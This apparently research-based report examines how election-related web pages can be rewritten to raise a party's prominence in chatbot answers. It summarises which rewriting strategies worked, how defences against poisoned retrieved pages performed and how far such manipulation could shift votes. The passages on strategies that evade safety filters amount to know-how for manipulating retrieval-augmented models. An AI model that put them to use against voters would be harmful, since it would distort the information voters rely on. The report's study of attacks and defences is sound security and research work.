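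The study measures a party's exposure in three ways. Mention coverage is the share of answers that mention the party. Share of voice is the party's share of the words about parties, with each sentence's words divided equally among the parties it names. Win rate is the share of answers in which the party gets the most words. For example, if an answer has a 20-word sentence naming parties A and B and a 10-word sentence naming only A, then A gets 20 words and B gets 10. A's share of voice is two thirds, and A wins that answer.

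A language model rewrote each page in 11 ways, which fall into four categories:

- Structure (2 strategies): a clearer layout, or a format designed for language models
- Argumentation (2): stressing what sets one option apart, or answering objections to it
- Evidence (3): adding quotations, statistics or references to authorities
- Style (4): smoother, simpler, more technical or more unusual wording.

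The next table shows the average change in share of voice, in percentage points, when the instructions named the party to promote.

| | Democrats, US | Large parties, Japan | Mid-sized parties, Japan | Small parties, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rewriting | 54.41% | 12.03% | 10.10% | 3.73% |
| Structure | +1.54 | +1.15 | +0.74 | +0.83 |
| Argumentation | +1.29 | +1.04 | +0.69 | +0.46 |
| Evidence | +1.09 | +0.35 | +0.28 | +0.20 |
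| Style | +0.83 | +0.09 | +0.01 | 0.00 |

These shifts are small, but they matter more to a party that starts with little. Structural rewriting raised the small Japanese parties' mention coverage from 28.6% to 32.7% and increased their win rate by about half, from 2.3% to 3.5%.

Adding quotations and statistics, which worked well in the earlier *GEO* study, did comparatively badly here. *GEO* measured how visible a page became, and a page can gain citations without making any party more prominent. Adding statistics still produced the largest US gain in share of voice, 3.7 points with Gemini. However, strategies that add evidence can introduce material that was not on the original page, and nobody systematically checked the rewrites for accuracy.

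Rewriting web pages helped mainly when the instructions named a party. The study made 36 comparisons across models, measures and categories. When the instructions named a target, 24 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain, and 18 still did after a stricter correction for repeated questions and multiple tests. When they named no target, only one comparison showed a significant gain, and it did not remain significant after the correction. This is because election pages usually discuss several parties. In the US, 92% of the retrieved pages mentioned both major parties, so a better-written page could help either one. Among the untargeted rewrites examined in Japan that stressed what set an option apart, about a quarter strengthened a rival and a quarter removed the target's name.

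The effect of a rewrite also depends on the model. For large Japanese parties, stressing what sets the party apart raised mention coverage by 9.6 points with GPT-4o mini, 1.8 with Gemini and 1.5 with GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini also declined to judge candidates more often than GPT-4o mini, so a rewrite could affect fewer of its answers. All three models are small or ageing by late 2026, and the study has no results for the strongest current ones.

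What voters reveal about themselves can affect a chatbot's answers more than any single page. The Democratic Party's share of voice in GPT-4o mini's answers was 61.1% for a self-described Democrat and 49.5% for a self-described Republican, a gap of 11.6 points. The gap was 3.4 points with GPT-5 mini and 3.0 with Gemini. The best rewriting strategy added about two points for the same Democratic user. When the profile described only religiosity, political interest and the weight given to a candidate's personality, GPT-4o mini's figure was 56.9% for both left-leaning and right-leaning voters.

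A publisher can't choose what voters say about themselves, so an attacker can't use this gap. But it could lead an auditor who compares answers to different users to mistake personalisation for manipulation. Rewriting worked about equally well for all 15 voter descriptions in the study.

In the (*b*, *d*) notation, these experiments cover a budget of one page. They do not establish an upper limit on *d*, because they report averages for 11 strategies and a determined attacker could look for a better one or alter several pages. The experiments could also overstate the effect, because using a fixed set of pages assumes that the rewritten page would still be retrieved. In the earlier live test with product pages, only part of the gain survived. The researchers avoided a live political test because the altered pages could have reached real voters.

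Share of voice also counts praise and criticism alike, so a sentence saying that a party's plan would bankrupt the country adds to that party's share. The study therefore can't show whether the extra words would win or lose votes.

### Can chatbots filter out manipulated pages?

*Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) cites a finding that AI search tools filter out 98.2% of traditional search-engine manipulation at the retrieval stage. Fluent, relevant text written with language models in mind is harder to stop.

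Zheng and colleagues tested defences on 247 general questions. For each question, they made two versions of one of the five source pages, one that kept the facts and one that added a false claim. Without a defence, the attack success rate averaged 55.7% across three openly available models, counting an answer as half a success if it hedged the false claim or gave it alongside the truth. Two general safety filters reduced this rate by at most 3.2 percentage points. They look for toxic or forbidden content, so they can miss a politely worded false claim. A third tool checked whether the answer matched the retrieved pages, which is little help when one of those pages contains the false claim. With one model, it also rejected 98.4% of the answers based on unaltered pages.

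A small detector that Zheng and colleagues trained on pairs of honest and distorted rewrites did much better. It cut the success rate by 26.5 points with almost no loss in answer quality, but the remaining rate, about 29%, is still more than half the original.

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, report a much larger reduction in the attacks' success rate, from 50.3% to 6.2% on average across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their defence has two parts. A ranking model learns to place an original page above its optimised version, and written guidelines, refined from past successes and failures, instruct the chatbot on how to treat the pages that remain. With GPT-5.5, either part alone left a success rate of about 10%, and the two together left 5%. With the defence, answers used 94% as much material from ordinary pages as they did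 when the set of pages had not been attacked. A filter for statistically odd wording had almost no effect, and a fixed warning in the chatbot's instructions lowered the average only to 47%.

The 6% and the 29% are not comparable, because the two teams define a successful attack differently. Zheng and colleagues count an attack as successful when the answer adopts a false claim. In Li and colleagues' test, the rewritten pages stay faithful to the originals, and an attack succeeds when the answer uses the page as a source. Their defence therefore penalises a page for being optimised even if everything on it is true. Each test contained nine ordinary pages and one optimised page. If most campaigns and newspapers start optimising their pages, such a defence could demote much of the relevant material.

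A simpler defence is to block whole sites. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov removed eight platforms with user-written content, such as Reddit, from the searches of an open research tool. This stops attacks through those platforms, and the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though they warn that the score may not reflect the loss of first-hand experience. It does not stop attacks through party websites or paid articles. Using a language model to screen every retrieved page instead would increase the number of model calls by 33% to 61%. Comparing finished reports with clean ones did not help, because a manipulated report differed from its clean version by only a sentence or so.

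These results hold only for the attacks tested, so none is a guarantee. Li and colleagues mention one system, RobustRAG, that offers certified robustness. It has the model answer from separate passages and then combines the answers, much as PORE combines votes from many recommenders. The paper points out that defences of this kind assume the harmful text contains falsehoods, hidden instructions or an answer that the attacker wants repeated. A truthful page that is well designed to attract citations contains none of these.

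Companies may have made their commercial chatbots harder to influence through web content without publishing how. Jordan Haines is chief technology officer of Run for Something, a progressive group whose CampSight tool tracks what chatbots say about candidates. He told Reuters, in *Exclusive-US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, that in 2025 his team had seen Reddit remarks turn up in AI answers the next day, but that his fears hadn't really come true in 2026. This is the impression of one practitioner who tracks these answers professionally.

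### When does campaign writing become manipulation?

The best-documented campaign plan comes from the 2026 race for governor of Massachusetts. Reuters obtained a presentation that Visigent, a Texas firm, had prepared for the Republican challenger, Mike Minogue. Visigent proposed creating hundreds of policy pages and citations on sites that chatbots often cite, buying placements on well-regarded sites, and producing YouTube and Reddit content. The firm would then track the chatbots' answers and keep changing the content until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. The top success fee was $200,000 for a "category win". The campaign did not respond to Reuters, and there is no public evidence that it carried out the plan.

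Buying placements would also get around the content-injection barrier. A news site is rated as having a medium barrier because it has editors, but the rating doesn't account for whether the site sells space.

Most campaign work is more modest. Haines told WTOP News, in *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026), that campaigns were adding question-and-answer pages and replacing brief policy blurbs with detailed positions. Dustin Lloyd, a candidate in Missouri, published such a page after chatbots had barely reflected his priorities, according to Digital Trends. Later answers linked his background to his policy goals. The page plausibly caused this change, but chatbots' answers also change when nobody is trying to manipulate them, and nobody compared the later answers with answers produced without the page.

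The techniques used give little help in separating legitimate optimisation from manipulation. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) point out in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* that matching a page's wording to the questions people ask is normal practice in search optimisation. It also makes language models more likely to recommend the page. Li and colleagues say that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent, not mechanism, and a filter can't detect intent. Martinez (2026) warns in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* that a strict filter may penalise small publishers who describe their own products honestly, while a lax one favours whoever can produce the most content. In an election, a strict filter could penalise a local candidate with one website.

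Checking whether a page's claims are true, or whether a campaign paid for it without disclosing that, is easier than establishing its author's motive. The Denver candidate's profiles raise no obvious problem with accuracy or disclosure. Whether Visigent's plan raised either problem would depend on what the pages said and how the host sites labelled them.

Neither test detects a campaign that openly publishes hundreds of accurate pages and crowds out everyone else's. A chatbot provider could limit how many of an answer's sources one party may control, similar to the proposed cap on candidates per party in Smartvote's ranking. But the provider would have to know who controls each page, so the limit would miss undisclosed paid articles.

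## How large must a manipulation be to change an election result?

A party that gains 200% in visibility appears three times as often in a tool's recommendations, but it does not get three times as many votes. Many voters never use the tool, and most of those who do would vote the same way without it. The share of all votes that a manipulation gains is roughly

votes gained = *u* · *r* · *f*

where *u* is the share of voters who use the tool, *r* is the share of users whose recommendation switches to the party, and *f* is the share of those users who vote for the party as a result. Users who switch away from the party have to be subtracted from *r*.

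Suppose a party has 2.5% of the visibility and 2.5% of the vote, and a manipulation triples its visibility to 7.5%. Suppose also that 20% of voters use the tool, the five extra percentage points redirect 5% of users, and 10% of redirected users follow the new advice. The party then gains 0.20 · 0.05 · 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1% of all votes. Its vote share rises from 2.5% to 2.6%, a relative gain of 4%.

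Whether redirecting 0.1% of votes changes the result depends on the margin of victory. If every redirected vote comes from the leading party, each one closes the gap by two votes, so the manipulation can overturn a lead of up to 0.2 percentage points. If the votes come from other parties, it can overturn a lead of up to 0.1 points.

### How many users follow the advice?

The assumed 10% is higher than the best recent estimates. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Frese, Hix and Lachat (2025) studied EuroMPmatch, a voting advice application, during the 2024 European Parliament elections in Germany, Italy and France. They compared parties that narrowly came first in a user's ranking with parties that narrowly missed first place. Both match the user almost equally well, so any difference in support probably comes from the ranking itself. Coming first raised the probability of getting the user's vote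 by 2 to 6 percentage points.

In the same project, Frese and colleagues ran an experiment with 6,501 people and encouraged a random half to use the tool. This had no detectable effect on turnout or on how many people changed their minds about which party to vote for (about 18% in both groups). This is compatible with the earlier result if the tool affects which party switchers choose but not how many people switch. An attacker only needs to influence which party they choose, so finding no extra switching doesn't show that manipulated advice is harmless.

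Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues, in *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*, ran a similar test before the 2024 British election. They sent half of about 3,350 survey participants to a voting advice application, and these participants had to complete it to get a code for continuing the survey. The other half answered the same 25 policy questions without seeing a result, so the team knew what advice this group would have received.

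Seeing the advice immediately raised the share of people who intended to vote for their top-ranked party by 3.7 percentage points. The effect on actual votes was 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. But it was 6.7 points among people who had been undecided and practically zero among the rest. Britain's electoral system probably weakens the effect, because many voters avoid small parties that can't win their constituency. When the team counted tactical voters under the party they preferred, the overall effect rose to 3 points.

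University of Exeter's *Influence of voting advice web tools is limited during elections* describes a randomized experiment around Istanbul's 2019 local elections, in which voting advice changed candidate choice mainly among centrist voters. The effect disappeared within two months, so timing also matters to an attacker.

### Why surveys and experiments disagree

Older research suggests much larger effects. *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, by Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz, combined 55 estimates from 22 studies with 73,673 participants. It reports odds ratios, which are the odds of an outcome among users divided by the odds among non-users, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

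| Outcome | All studies | Experiments only |
|---|---|---|
| Voting at all | 1.87 | 1.24 |
| Changing one's vote choice | 1.44 | 1.04 |

If 18% of non-users switch parties, an odds ratio of 1.44 means that 24% of users switch, and an odds ratio of 1.04 means that 18.6% do. Neither experimental average is statistically distinguishable from no effect.

The main reason for the gap is that people choose whether to use these tools. In a 2007 Swiss election survey, 72.7% of Smartvote users had voted, compared with 46.4% of non-users, but users were already more interested in politics. Part of the difference in turnout therefore comes from that interest rather than from the tool.

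Asking users whether the tool influenced them is even less reliable, because people are poor judges of what caused their behaviour and survey respondents are volunteers. "Influenced" can also mean that the advice confirmed an existing choice. Berdoz and colleagues report that 67% of Smartvote users said it had influenced their voting behaviour, citing Ladner and Pianzola (2010), *Do Voting Advice Applications Have an Effect on Electoral Participation*, but that paper does not contain this result. Its closest figure, 67.2%, is the share of users who had voted in 2003 and said Smartvote did not influence whether they voted in 2007. The 67% may come from a companion paper, Ladner, Fivaz and Pianzola (2010), *Impact of Voting Advice Applications on Voters' Decision-Making*, which covers vote choice and reports strong evidence of an effect.

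Experiments can also fail to detect a real effect. Germann and colleagues describe a Swiss experiment in which 83% of the people encouraged to use a voting advice application did so, but so did 69% of the control group. The encouragement therefore led at most 14% of the sample to use the tool. If the tool changed the votes of 5% of those people, the two groups would differ by 0.7 percentage points, which a small study would not detect.

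### Did Smartvote bring 58,000 people to the polls?

Estimates of Smartvote's effect on turnout in 2007 show how much depends on the method.

| Method | Source | Extra voters |
|---|---|---|
| Users' own reports, extended to all users | Fivaz and Nadig | 150,000 |
| Comparison of users with similar non-users | Germann and Gemenis | 58,000 |
| Reports by users who had not voted in 2003 | Ladner and Pianzola | 14,368 to 25,127 |

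The middle estimate comes from Germann and Gemenis (2019), in *Getting out the Vote with Voting Advice Applications*. They weighted the Smartvote non-users in the Swiss election survey to match the users, as a group, in age, education, past voting and other traits. They then attributed the remaining difference in turnout to Smartvote. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 10,000 to 101,000 extra voters.

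As a check, they applied the same weights to earlier cantonal elections, held when no voting advice application was available. Future Smartvote users had been 8 percentage points more likely than others to vote in those elections, and the weighting removed this difference. This suggests the weighting works, but it can't rule out an unmeasured cause specific to 2007, such as unusual interest in that campaign.

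*Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* (2021) uses the fact that Smartvote reached different cantons at different times, and finds no effect on turnout. Comparing whole cantons avoids bias from who chooses to use the tool, but an increase of 1.2 percentage points, the equivalent of 58,000 voters, may be too small to distinguish from ordinary changes in turnout. The estimate of 58,000 is therefore plausible but not established.

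A manipulation could use higher turnout to change the result only by mobilizing one side more than the other, and none of these studies tested that. If the 58,000 extra voters had split between the parties like everyone else, every party's share would have stayed the same.

### Which link matters most?

Because the three shares multiply, doubling any of them doubles the number of votes gained. The shares differ in how much they can vary and who controls them. The table applies the measured range for the share who follow advice to several hypothetical attacks.

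| Scenario | Use | Redirected | Follow | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening example | 20% | 5% | 10% | 0.10% |
| Same attack, low estimate of following | 20% | 5% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Same attack, high estimate of following | 20% | 5% | 6% | 0.06% |
| A party triples its visibility from 15% to 45% | 20% | 30% | 4% | 0.24% |
| Same gain with Finland's level of use | 68% | 30% | 6% | 1.22% |
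| Every user redirected | 20% | 100% | 6% | 1.20% |

The share of users redirected matters most to an attacker, because it is the factor the attacker controls and it can range from almost nothing to nearly everyone. A better matching method can reduce this share. But few users follow the recommendations, which limits what any attack can achieve. With Swiss levels of use, even complete control of the recommendations would gain only about 1.2% of the vote. The true figure could be lower, since users would probably distrust obviously wrong advice. It could also be higher, because Smartvote users are more likely to vote than other people and so cast more than 20% of the votes.

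A single seat is easier to change than a majority. Each of Zurich's 36 seats in the National Council represents about 2.8% of the canton's vote. If a party's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between two seat thresholds, an extra 0.1 percentage points wins it another seat about 3.6% of the time. Across all 200 seats in the Council, the same gain adds 0.2 seats on average, or roughly a one-in-five chance of an extra seat.

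Contests between candidates on the same list can be closer still. Swiss voters can choose individual candidates from several lists and give a favourite two votes. In a canton with 400,000 voters, under the opening example's assumptions, an attack promoting one candidate would redirect 4,000 users and win over 400 of them. They could give that candidate up to 800 votes, enough to overtake another candidate on the same list who was 500 votes ahead.

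The estimates above concern parties, and nobody has established how often users follow advice about individual candidates. However, the study of Smartvote's introduction across cantons found that voters split their ballots more often once the tool was available, and no party seemed to benefit. This suggests the advice affects which candidates win seats more than which parties win them.

### Feeds and chatbots

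The same calculation works for chatbots, but the inputs are less certain. Nearly 5% of British voters had used a chatbot to decide how to vote, and rewriting one page raised a small Japanese party's win rate by 1.2 points. If both figures held in the same election and 6% of the affected voters followed the chatbot's answer, the party would gain about 36 votes in every million. If all the voters who consulted a chatbot used the same one, and its company made every answer favour one party, that party could gain up to 0.3% of the vote, again assuming that 6% followed the answer.

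The 6% figure comes from voting advice applications and may not apply to chatbots, which can argue with a voter and answer objections. Garzia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Velez, Green and Sevi titled *Chatbot voting advice applications inform but seldom sway young unaligned voters*. The conclusion in that title is a reason not to assume a much higher rate, at least for chatbots designed to give neutral advice. A chatbot designed to persuade could have a different effect.

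A feed gives no explicit advice, so *f* has to mean the share of people who change their vote because they have seen more of a candidate. The estimate of 2 to 6 percentage points can't be applied directly to feeds, because repeated exposure over several weeks is very different from seeing one ranking.

### How many voters would an attacker have to influence?

The calculation so far gives the number of votes that a manipulation can win. Givi, Delabays and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Democratic Electoral Processes to Computational Propaganda*, built a mathematical model of how many an attacker needs. Each simulated voter has a natural opinion, made up of an affinity for each party, and interacts with everyone whose natural opinion is close enough. The voter's final opinion settles halfway between their natural opinion and the average final opinion of those contacts:

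final opinion = (natural opinion + average opinion of contacts) / 2

The voter then chooses the party with the highest affinity. The attacker shifts the natural opinions of voters one after another towards the runner-up, starting with those who are closest to switching, until the result changes. The measure of resilience is the effort, which is the share of voters the attacker had to influence:

effort = voters influenced / all voters

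If an attacker flips the result in a district of 2,001 voters by influencing 40 of them, the effort is 2%. Elections with a clear winner require more effort. In close two-party elections, the effort is greater when the electorate is less polarized and when voters interact with people whose opinions are further from their own. The attacker targets people near the middle, who have few contacts to keep their opinions from shifting when the electorate is polarized.

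Givi and colleagues then compared electoral systems in 1,500 artificial countries with two parties. The most resilient system was proportional representation in about 65% of them, giving all of a state's seats to the winning party in about 25%, and electing one representative per state in under 10%. Under proportional representation, each seat takes fewer votes to flip, but the attacker has to flip more seats to gain a majority. This fits the Swiss calculation, in which an attacker could gain one seat but not a majority.

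The evidence that the model describes real elections is limited. Givi and colleagues compared it with US House elections from 2012 to 2020 and found a correlation of 0.65 between how often each district changed hands and how easily it flipped in the model. But they had given the model each district's partisan lean, and almost any theory would predict that lopsided districts rarely change hands. The comparison therefore doesn't test the findings on polarization or proportional representation.

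The attacker in the model is also unusually capable, because it knows every voter's opinion and can choose exactly the right voters to influence. Someone who manipulates a matching method would need to influence more people, because the manipulation redirects users wherever they live, including in districts where their votes don't change the result. In the model, rival campaigns never respond and everyone votes.

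An election can also be resilient in this sense without being fair. Givi and colleagues found that gerrymandering, or drawing district boundaries to favour one party, can make a close election harder to overturn because it builds in an advantage for that party.

### Does manipulation matter if the result stands?

One argument that manipulation matters even when it doesn't change the result is based on equal treatment. Ladner and colleagues cite the legal scholar Rütsche, who holds that a voting advice application should guarantee equal treatment of all parties and candidates. On this view, a candidate who drops from the top of the rankings because a rival gamed the formula has been wronged, even if she would have lost anyway. This argument doesn't require an estimate of *f*.

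Every matching method favours some candidates, so unequal visibility can't be wrong in itself. The argument is strongest against deliberate acts, such as an operator choosing a formula to help a party. It is weaker against a candidate who answers "rather yes" under rules that apply to everyone, because rivals could do the same.

Manipulation may also damage trust. Voters who learn that someone has rigged a tool may stop believing its advice, or even the election result. A manipulation can also lead a court to annul an election without a proven effect on votes, as happened in Romania in 2024. But exaggerated claims about manipulation could damage trust too. An operator that discovers an attack should therefore publish an estimate of the votes affected along with the gain in visibility. A 200% gain in visibility, reported alone, could lead people to doubt a result that the attack had almost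 no chance of changing.
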